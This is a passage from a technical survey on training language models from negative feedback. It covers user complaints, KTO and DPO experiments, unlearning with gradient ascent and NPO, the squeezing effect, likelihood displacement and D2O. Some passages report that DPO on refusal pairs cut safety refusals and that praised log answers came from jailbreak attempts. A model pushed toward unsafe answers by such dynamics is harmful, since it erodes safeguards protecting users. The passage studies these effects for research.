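|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Praised answers | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Praised answers, then KTO with complaints | 74% | 75% | 79% |

Training on random conversations accounts for most of the improvement. Selecting praised answers added 3 to 6 points, and the KTO step added 1 to 4. Even the KTO gain may come from the extra training rather than from the complaints.

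Liu and colleagues repeated the KTO approach with less success. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded out of 10, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. With feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Mistral-7B rose from 3.09 to 3.88 on MT-Bench and barely changed on WildBench. Vicuna-7B, which could already chat, stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench. The labels may therefore help a base model learn to converse, but these results show little sign that they improve a chat model.

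One reason is that users' reactions depend on the prompts as well as the answers. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring expert knowledge. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, random prompts averaged 0.31, prompts whose answers drew complaints averaged 0.23, and prompts whose answers drew praise averaged 0.18. Many of the praised answers came from conversations in which users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it did. Training on the praised answers in this log would therefore mean training on lower-quality prompts, on average, and on some answers that the model should not have given. In WildChat, all three groups scored between 0.31 and 0.33, although the praised prompts were slightly more toxic than average.

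Refusals explain few of the complaints. They made up less than 3% of answers in each log and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among others.

### Turning a complaint into a better answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a note telling the landlord that the boiler is broken. The assistant writes a 200-word letter that begins "Dear Sir or Madam". The user replies, "Way too long, I'm texting him."

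A developer could reduce this reply to a label that marks the letter as bad. Training on that label would make the letter less probable. Some of the lost probability might go to a short text message, but some might go to another long letter or a refusal. The label also doesn't record that the letter's facts were right and only its length and tone were wrong.

The developer could instead give a model the request, the letter and the complaint, and ask for a revised answer. The model might write, "Hi, the boiler has stopped working and we have no hot water. Could you send someone today?" The developer can then use the two answers as a preference pair for DPO, with the text message preferred to the letter. However, a model wrote the preferred answer, and the user never saw it.

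The weakness of this approach is that the original request didn't mention a text message. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to guess at unstated wishes, and write a two-line text for someone who wanted a letter.

### Is it the label or the correction that helps?

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to separating the two. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to 20,000 prompts at a time, and trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate them. In one version the prompts were random. In another, they were prompts whose original answers had drawn a complaint, but GPT-4o-mini did not see the complaint. In a third, it saw the complaint and used it to revise the original answer. These are the results for WildChat:

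| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticized answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

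The difference between the third and fourth rows shows that knowing which answers had failed helped little at best. Vicuna gained 0.19 points on MT-Bench, Mistral lost 0.19, and neither model improved on WildBench. The wording of the complaints had a much larger effect. It raised both models' MT-Bench scores by about half a point but lowered both WildBench scores, leaving Vicuna's below where it was before any training. The pattern was similar on LMSYS-Chat-1M, except that the wording didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench.

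WildBench prompts are about five times as long as those in MT-Bench and usually spell out what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes can make it follow explicit instructions less closely. They also had a reward model compare the revised answers directly with fresh ones. It preferred the revised answer 9% of the time when given only the original WildChat request, and 44% of the time when also given the complaint. The revisions did respond to the complaints, but fresh answers from a stronger model were at least as good.

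Using a stronger model makes it harder to show that the complaints help, because GPT-4o-mini may have avoided many of the original faults without them. Jin and colleagues had a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, revise its own answers, and then trained it with DPO on the resulting pairs. OpenAI's o3 judged the model's answers before and after training against ChatGPT's original answers in conversations from WildChat users. The model won 32.5% of the comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on answers revised without the complaint, and 52.0% after training on answers revised with it.

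So about 70% of the gain did not depend on what the users had said. Much of the gain depended on a reward model that removed poor rewrites. Without it, training on the complaint-guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points. The wording of the complaints also added little on general benchmarks, at most about a point on length-controlled AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard. The comparison may understate the value of the wording, though, because Jin and colleagues had replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. The users were therefore complaining about answers that the model was never given.

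In both experiments, a good replacement answer contributed most and the bare label little. The user's words helped when the original request left something out.

### Comparing the answer before and after the complaint

Worded complaints can also be used as part of the training input. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) placed feedback in front of each prompt and trained a model to produce the answer that had earned it. To get good answers later, they put favorable feedback in front of new prompts. With one-word verdicts from "Horrible" to "Excellent", this matched a standard reinforcement learning method at summarizing Reddit posts, using about a fifth as many training prompts. With free-form critiques written by GPT-3.5, the trained model was no better than the one they started from, probably because every critique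 is different and the model can't learn to associate any single phrase with good answers.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this problem by using the model's own ability to understand a complaint. They take the original answer and compute the probability of each of its tokens twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The difference is the training signal:

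$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\,|\,x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\,|\,x,y_{<i})}$$

Here *o* is the user's follow-up, *y_i* is a token in the answer and *y*_{<*i*} is the tokens before it. Training makes a token more probable if *A_i* is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the boiler example, suppose the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, but only 0.06 given the follow-up saying that the user is sending a text. Then *A_i* for "Dear" is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If the probability of "boiler" is the same in both cases, its *A_i* is zero and training doesn't adjust it. The Cringe loss would penalize both words.

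When the model trains on its own answers, this amounts to moving its predictions toward those it makes when the complaint is in its context. The lost probability therefore goes to answers the model itself rates as better, which makes the method a kind of anchor. With logged data this is only approximately true, because other models wrote the answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from a subset of WildChat chosen for its signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it also improved on the other four tests. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard math and coding prompts. The other two models improved slightly. With unfiltered WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval gain shrank to 1.4 points and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly. Ordinary training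 on the logged answers halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score, so the gains did not come from imitating those answers.

Unrelated follow-ups did little harm. When a user asked for an email and then asked an arithmetic question, the signal was close to zero for every token. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to push the model toward unsafe answers.

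They did not test a version that used only a negative label. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) made a similar comparison using a related method, with critiques from a second model instead of users. Training on step-by-step critiques of the model's reasoning beat reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong labels by 16.1 percentage points. Since the training methods also differed, the critiques may not account for the whole gap. With the method held constant, giving the model a critique beat giving it a correct solution by 5.3 points. Knowing which step went wrong apparently helps more than seeing the right answer, but few users write critiques this thorough.

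### Reactions that users never type

Follow-up messages also leave out most of what users think. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, paid 1,058 people to use chatbots for tasks of their own choosing and to note their private reactions to the answers. These reactions were approving 72% of the time. The private notes contained about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but the messages in the same conversations contained only 450. A log of the messages alone would have given little idea of how satisfied users were.

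Only 2.9% of these users' messages retried or revised an earlier request, compared with 31% in WildChat. Stricter definitions explain some of the gap, but the study also used much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Written complaints may become rarer as answers improve.

The private notes also helped with training. The researchers had Qwen3.5-4B rewrite the unsatisfactory answers and trained it with DPO. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 24.6% to 44.0% when users' messages guided the rewrites, and to 47.9% when their private notes did. But the notes also yielded more than twice as many answers to fix as the messages did, so it isn't clear whether the extra gain came from better guidance or more examples.

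Developers can't normally see such notes, so some researchers try to infer the missing reactions. *WildReward* (2026) uses a language model to grade users' follow-up messages on a five-point scale, then trains a reward model on the grades. The top grade requires explicit satisfaction. If a message is neutral, such as "Okay, next question", the grader may raise or lower the grade based on the quality of the answer. This produces more positive examples, but those grades reflect the grader's assessment rather than the user's.

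Mouse movements are another possible source of feedback, and they are available for good answers as well as bad ones. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. When workers saw two answers side by side, a classifier that used only the text predicted their preference 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A classifier that also used mouse and eye movements reached 64%, partly because people tend to finish reading answers they like.

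Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models with a variant of DPO. Predictions from text alone improved the models' answers by 0.12 points on a 10-point scale, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, while predictions that used mouse movements improved them by 0.35. The workers' stated preferences improved them by only 0.11, perhaps because the training method gave more weight to confident predictions and the stated preferences had no confidence scores. These workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer, so the mouse movements of ordinary users may be harder to interpret.

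## Unlearning: pushing outputs down with no good examples

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. The developer collects the unwanted text in a forget set and trains the model to make it less probable. Like a log of flagged answers, the forget set contains outputs the model should not give and no replacements for them. It also lacks the hints about a better answer that users give when they explain what was wrong, so unlearning is the purest case of negative-only training.

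Unlearning and alignment from negative feedback differ in what counts as success. Unlearning aims to match a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. That model might make up a fluent but false answer when asked about a forgotten person, so an unlearned model that does the same has succeeded. In alignment, a user who flags a false answer usually wants the true one.

### One step down

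The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training makes a text more probable by lowering the loss −log π(*y*|*x*). Gradient ascent raises that loss, so the text becomes less probable.

The effect is easiest to see for a single token. Let *z_i* be the score, or logit, that softmax converts into token *i*'s probability. The log-probability of a bad token D is therefore

$$\log p_D = z_D-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

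A small increase in *z_D* raises the first term by the same amount and the second by *p_D* times that amount, so the slope is 1 − *p_D*. A small increase in any other logit affects only the second term, and its slope is −*p_i*. To lower log *p_D* with a step of size η, training moves each logit against its slope:

$$z_D\leftarrow z_D-\eta\,(1-p_D),\qquad z_i\leftarrow z_i+\eta\,p_i$$

The bad token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability. Here is one step of size 1 on four tokens:

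| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| D (bad) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

D's probability was already low, so it fell by only 0.008. A's probability rose by 0.103, and almost all of that came from B and C. Nobody had judged A, B or C, so B may have been the best choice.

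If the step had raised the logits of A, B and C equally, their proportions would have stayed the same, and A would have ended at about 0.706. The KL-penalized objective described earlier redistributes lost probability in proportion like this, but gradient ascent favors A because A was already more likely than B or C.

When the bad token is likely, the same step can instead raise all the other tokens. Suppose D starts at 0.70 and the others at 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The step lowers D to 0.595 and raises the others to 0.280, 0.113 and 0.012. In general, a small step raises another token's probability only if that probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, minus *p_D*. This threshold is 0.53 in the first example, where only A exceeds it, and below zero in the second.

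### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that pushing down a bad label in a simple classifier always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most probable other label. The remaining labels tend to lose probability, especially if the bad label was already improbable and if the model concentrates its probability on a few options, as trained language models do. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect with softmax alone, without a neural network, so the effect isn't specific to language models.

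Logged data makes the problem worse, because another model or an earlier version may have written the flagged output, and the current policy may assign it a very low probability. The output also stays in the dataset however improbable it becomes. After two more steps on the first example, A would be at 0.949, B at 0.038, C at 0.013 and D below 0.0001, and the next pass through the data would push D down again. A model trained on its own fresh samples would almost never produce D by then, so training would seldom push D down further.

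The push also does not weaken as it succeeds. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *As Simple as Fine-tuning* that the factor 1 − *p* shrinks as ordinary training raises a token's probability toward 1, so the updates fade, but grows toward 1 as gradient ascent lowers the probability toward 0. The logarithm of a probability also has no minimum, so gradient ascent never reaches an endpoint.

Ren and Sutherland found the squeezing effect in real language models too, even when they trained on preference pairs. They trained Pythia and Qwen models with DPO on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probability of many outputs, including the preferred answer, the rejected answer and paraphrases of both. In the runs they describe in detail, all of these became less probable, and the lost probability went to the model's most likely tokens. When they took the model's most likely token at each position in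 the preferred answer, the average log-probability of the resulting sequences rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). Ordinary training on the preferred answers had raised those answers' log-probability by less, from −130 to −90. They suggest that this sharpening helps explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

### How gradient ascent ends in gibberish

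In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the collapse on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They started with a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Forget quality, the benchmark's measure of forgetting, is a *p*-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without those authors. A higher value means the two are harder to tell apart, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A separate score, model utility, measures what the model still knows about everything else.

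With gradient ascent, utility soon fell to zero. When the researchers asked who the first US president was, the model kept repeating the fragment "narr". The forget set had nothing to do with presidents, but the same parameters produce every answer, so strongly suppressing outputs for one set of prompts affects the answers to others.

Forget quality rose briefly and then fell as well, because gibberish does not resemble the answers of a model that never learned the facts. It peaked at the sixth step in the 1% task. A developer could try to stop training at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak occurred.

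Simpler measures can miss the collapse. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a smaller Llama model, after gradient ascent, about the parents of an author it was meant to forget. The model repeated the word "always" hundreds of times. It scored zero on both the probability of the original answer and word overlap with that answer, which counts as perfect forgetting on these measures. A developer who checked only that the flagged outputs had disappeared would also miss the collapse.

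Zhang and colleagues also added a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the data the model should keep. This made gradient ascent less destructive, but only for some questions. The model correctly answered a question about a retained author. On the president question, it named George Washington but then produced "narrated by narrative narrator", and it still answered questions about forgotten authors with only "narr". BlenderBot's incoherent replies in hostile conversations followed a similar pattern.

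### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), starts from the DPO loss and deletes the term for the preferred output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

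$$W=\frac{2\,\pi(y|x)^{\beta}}{\pi(y|x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta}}$$

The weight depends on how far the output's probability has already fallen. With β = 0.1, it takes these values:

| log(π/π_ref) | (π/π_ref)^β | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.368 | 0.54 |
| −50 | 0.0067 | 0.013 |

These log-ratios are for whole outputs, so −50 for a 50-token answer means that each token's probability has fallen, on average, to about 37% of its former value. At that point the update is about 1/75 as strong as under gradient ascent, so further passes over the same answer do little. A β close to zero would keep the weight near 1 and make NPO behave like gradient ascent.

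NPO's loss cannot fall below zero, but it reaches zero only when the output has no probability left, so in principle the model keeps moving. Zhang and colleagues calculated how fast a model moves in a much simpler setting, logistic regression with two possible labels. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the distance requires roughly squaring that number. The proof assumes that the examples are nearly unrelated to one another and no more numerous than the model's input dimensions. Answers in a real forget set share grammar and vocabulary, so the result suggests but does not guarantee that language models drift more slowly under NPO.

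The slow drift made a large difference in the experiments. Only NPO and its variants achieved meaningful forgetting on the 5% task, and only NPO with a retain loss did so on the 10%, 20% and 30% tasks while preserving much of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues then gave the retain loss 5 times the weight of the NPO term for the 50% task and 12 times for the 90% task. With these weights, the method passed the 0.05 threshold on both tasks, with utility above 0.55.

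The retain loss also improved forgetting. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as the retain loss's weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell at 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts that fill them. In one example's original answer, an author's father was an occupational therapist and the mother was a meteorologist. After NPO with a retain loss, the model answered that they were a blacksmith and a midwife. This is good unlearning, but a developer responding to a complaint about a wrong occupation would have replaced one error with another.

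### What NPO leaves behind

At the start of training, the weight in NPO is 1 for every output because the policy and the reference model are identical. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Simplicity Prevails* that the weight stayed close to 1 for most examples throughout the first epoch, so NPO initially behaved like gradient ascent and much of the loss of utility came early. NPO also unlearned the longer answers better, with a forget quality of 0.81 for the longer half and 0.58 for the shorter half.

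SimNPO, an alternative to NPO, uses the output's average log-probability per token instead of comparing the output with a reference model. This gives short answers more weight at the start of training. On TOFU's 5% task, forget quality rose from 0.79 with NPO to 0.99 with SimNPO, while utility hardly changed (0.57 to 0.58).

NPO had a more basic problem in a test on news articles. It suppressed the articles' wording but left most of the knowledge. The model's score for reproducing the articles word for word fell from 58.3 to 2.5, but its score for answering questions about their content fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, compared with 33.3 for a model that had never seen them. NPO also lowered the score on articles the model should have remembered, from 54.3 to 37.6. SimNPO did somewhat better, scoring 44.8 on questions about the articles to be forgotten and 39.7 on the articles to be remembered.

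Li and colleagues trace this failure to the squeezing effect. They asked which language an author wrote in, after training the model to forget her. The original model had answered that she typically wrote in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, that exact answer had a probability of only 0.06, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." Li and colleagues also sampled many answers from the original model and found that the most probable ones were the closest in meaning to the answer being unlearned. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these answers more probable. Gradient ascent later destroyed them along with everything else, while NPO kept them probable.

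A model may have no likely paraphrase of the output being suppressed. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a "seesaw" in which the second most likely token replaces the suppressed one if the model had several likely tokens to choose from. When it had only one, the probability spread over random tokens.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to push down the model's other confident answers as well. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, NPO reduced the model's accuracy from 64% to 27%, but its general knowledge score also fell, from 58% to 44%. The version of their method that suppresses whole sampled answers reached 26% while keeping general knowledge at 54%. This suits unlearning because an answer close to a forbidden one is usually forbidden too. It could do harm when the feedback consists of user complaints. If a user flags an answer over one wrong date, the same answer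 with the right date is probably among the model's other confident answers, so the method would suppress it too.

NPO may also leave a model fragile. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a test in which a model unlearned with NPO and a technique meant to make it more stable was trained further on a little of the forgotten text. The model's score on book content it was supposed to keep fell from about 32.8 to 8.7 within 50 steps, even though the further training should have restored knowledge. This is a result for one method on one benchmark, but developers who update a product repeatedly as complaints arrive could face the same problem.

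Some newer methods set a stopping point. *H2DF* (2026) gives the loss on forgotten examples a target range, so that training no longer raises it indefinitely. Mao and colleagues designed a loss for preference training in which the push on each token is strongest when its probability equals the reference model's and fades as the probability moves away in either direction. For a bad token whose probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.002, the push on its logit is about 0.2, compared with almost 1 under gradient ascent. The loss needs only good or bad labels on single outputs. At the start of training, though, this loss, NPO and gradient ascent all raise the other logits in the same proportions, so all three initially favor the tokens the model already favored.

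### When the preferred output loses probability too

Adding a preferred output doesn't guarantee that it gains the probability the rejected output loses. DPO rewards only a wider gap between the two, and the gap also widens if both fall and the rejected one falls further. In likelihood displacement, training meant to favor good outputs makes them less likely, and probability moves to outputs nobody labelled.

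In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and used DPO to train them to prefer one answer to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

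The reason lies in how a model computes logits. It summarizes the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and stores another list for each token. To get a token's logit, it multiplies the hidden state and that token's list entry by entry and adds up the results. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

Suppose each word's list has just two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how emphatic it is. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1), so a step of size 1 makes the hidden state less negative and less emphatic. The logit of "Never" falls by 4 and that of "No" by 2, which widens the gap as intended. But the logit of "Yes" rises by 2, because the subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining difference happens to point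 toward "Yes".

Razin and colleagues then tested whether this could undermine safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and had each write two answers to each of a set of harmful prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and they trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

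After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models had written all the training answers themselves, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent displacement.

To predict which pairs cause it, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let *S*⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred answer and *S*⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Then

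$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S^{+},S^{-}\rangle-\lVert S^{+}\rVert^{2}$$

The first term is large when the model represents the two answers similarly, and the second subtracts the preferred answer's similarity to itself. The higher the score, the more the preferred answer's probability should fall. Razin and colleagues trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the probability fell more in groups with higher scores. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of their final hidden states alone.

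Mathematics is especially prone to the problem because a right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token. DPO updates are meant to weaken as the gap between the two answers grows, but Mao and colleagues argue that this fails when only one token differs, because the gap stays small. If two tokens start out equally likely and the right one becomes 16 times as likely as the wrong one, DPO with β = 0.1 still updates at 86% of its initial strength. There are also few correct answers to receive the displaced probability, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes in explaining why DPO tends to harm mathematical reasoning.

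### Remedies for displacement

Razin and colleagues solved this by discarding most of the data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

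*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against filtering, which wastes data. Its method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs and trains on them as part of a curriculum. With Llama-3-8B, it beat two losses that add a term to protect the preferred answer. This doesn't conflict with the results of Razin and colleagues, because they measured refusals and this comparison measured general alignment.

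Another approach is to make the rejected answer more probable before pushing it down. Ren and Sutherland first trained a model on both the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, then ran DPO. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one trained only on preferred answers. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. More of the probability that DPO removed came from the rejected answer itself, as in the example where D started at 0.70.

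Several methods from 2026 change how training treats the rejected answer:

- *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the update when the rejected answer is already unlikely.
- Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, penalize very low probabilities for the tokens in a rejected answer, since many of those tokens are correct grammar or sound reasoning. They also train on the preferred answer directly.
- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and uses a training method that avoids them.

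*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) looks for the cause of displacement in the KL penalty. This is one of many penalties that average a function *f*(*t*) over the reference model's outputs, where *t* is an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The paper proves that such a penalty can resist displacement only if *f* has its minimum at *t* = 1 or above. The KL penalty fails this condition because its function, *t* log *t*, is lowest at about *t* = 0.37. There is no proof that the condition is sufficient. A replacement called SquaredPO reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, mostly in tests with one model and one dataset.

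### From pairs to complaints alone

When a developer has only complaints, no push toward a preferred answer counteracts the squeezing effect. Suppose the model in the two-number example gives "No" a probability of 0.6, "Never" 0.1 and "Yes" 0.3, and a user flags "Never". A step of size 1 against "Never" alone lowers the logit of "No" by 4.2 and raises that of "Yes" by 4.2, about twice the shifts the pair produced. Flags on rude refusals could make a model refuse less often, even if every user who complained would have accepted a polite refusal. Razin and colleagues tested only pairs, so this is a prediction from the mechanism.

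Some results from paired training don't carry over to training on bad outputs alone. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the answers a model gave at the end of training and checked whether each earlier update had moved the model toward them. With NPO, the updates did so at every checkpoint, which suggests that pushing outputs down steers a model steadily toward particular replacements even though nobody chose them. In DPO, the negative part of the update had this effect only late in training and only on prompts from a different dataset. In reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, it had no stable effect of this kind. NPO is therefore a better guide than DPO to what training on complaints alone would do.

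Many remedies for displacement are also unavailable. Without a preferred answer, the developer can't calculate a CHES score or add ordinary training on good answers. Ren and Sutherland's preparatory step could work with rejected outputs alone, but the developer would first have to teach the model the outputs that users complained about.

The remaining methods need only the bad output and, in most cases, a reference model. They include NPO's weight, Mao and colleagues' loss, smaller updates for unlikely outputs, and a floor under token probabilities. All limit how much the model changes, but none indicates which other outputs are good. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise criticizes NPO for having no explicit positive signal.

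A retain loss provides some of that information if its examples resemble the flagged ones. TOFU meets this condition because its questions about retained authors have the same form as its questions about forgotten ones. If a developer's log has no good answers to prompts like the flagged ones, the model's own samples are the most obvious substitute.

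## D2O and PMPO: learning from rejected outputs with an anchor

Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) and Google DeepMind's PMPO, both from 2024, can learn when every label is negative. D2O trains a model to prefer its own samples to outputs that people have rejected, and those samples hold the model in place. PMPO can do without good answers and relies on a KL term as its anchor.

### Own samples in place of good answers

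Duan, Yi and colleagues designed D2O in *Negating Negatives* (2024) because they distrusted the preferred answers in safety data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers to risky questions, both answers are unsafe in 47% of pairs. DPO trains the model to favor the less bad of the two, which may teach it to give unsafe answers. Duan and colleagues therefore discarded the preferred answers and kept only answers that annotators had marked unsafe.

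In place of the preferred answer in the DPO loss, D2O uses an average over *K* of the model's own samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y_l* is the rejected answer and *y*₁ to *y_K* are the samples. The constants α and β, both 0.1 in the main experiments, set how much each side counts. The general version allows a different reference model on each side, but Duan and colleagues used the original model for both.

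The averaging matters because some samples will be bad. If DPO paired each sample separately with the rejected answer, it would give the largest updates to the pairs whose sample had lost the most probability. A harmful sample that resembles the rejected answer tends to lose probability along with it, so DPO would put the most weight on raising that sample's probability again. D2O weights all samples for a prompt equally, so ten acceptable samples can dilute the effect of a harmful one.

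The experiments used 14,016 prompts with one rejected answer each. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, wrote 11 answers to each prompt, or 154,176 in all. Before each prompt, the researchers inserted one of 11 moral instructions, such as a request to avoid anything dangerous, illegal or racist. They removed the instructions for training, so the model learned to give the same answers without them.

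| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.6 |
| Gradient ascent on rejected answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% | 38.6 |
| Imitating the samples only | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% | 27.0 |
| DPO on human pairs, same prompts | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% | 38.6 |
| DPO on all 297,394 human pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% | 37.8 |
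| DPO on samples paired with rejected answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% | 38.6 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% | 38.7 |

The harmfulness and helpfulness scores come from reward models and have no natural zero, so only the differences between scores matter. GPT-4 judged which response won, with instructions to put harmlessness first. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

D2O produced the least harmful model without reducing its knowledge, and beat DPO trained on 21 times as many human pairs. But helpfulness fell by 1.3 points. The reward model that scored harmfulness was trained on the same dataset, so the human ratings are a useful check. Two annotators compared answers to 200 prompts and rated D2O's the least harmful, and about as helpful as those from DPO trained on the full data.

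Imitating the samples without using the rejected answers reduced harmfulness half as much as D2O did, so both the samples and the rejected answers contributed to D2O's result. Imitation alone also lowered the MMLU score by almost 12 points, though much of that drop may be due to its learning rate, which was 100 times higher than D2O's.

### When the samples are bad too

Duan and colleagues assume that the samples are not harmful. They also tested what happens when this assumption is weaker by having Alpaca answer the questions without the moral instructions.

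| Version of D2O | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| Samples written without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| No samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |

Without the instructions, the model's harmfulness score barely improved on Alpaca's 1.36. When GPT-4 compared its answers with those of Alpaca, the model it started from, it won about 22% of comparisons and lost about 20%, so it was hardly better. Duan and colleagues point out that GPT-4 judged 80% of its answers to be at least as good as Alpaca's, but that figure includes ties.

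Removing the samples altogether leaves the NPO loss, up to a constant factor. Training without this anchor reduced harmfulness more than training with uninstructed samples did. This is probably because Alpaca answered many of the risky questions harmfully, so training with its samples made some harmful answers less likely while making similar ones more likely.

D2O uses only negative human labels, but people also write its moral instructions, which describe what a good answer looks like. These instructions are easy to write when the goal is to avoid well-known harms. But a developer with a log of mixed complaints would first have to work out what to ask for, and the model would have to be able to do it when asked.

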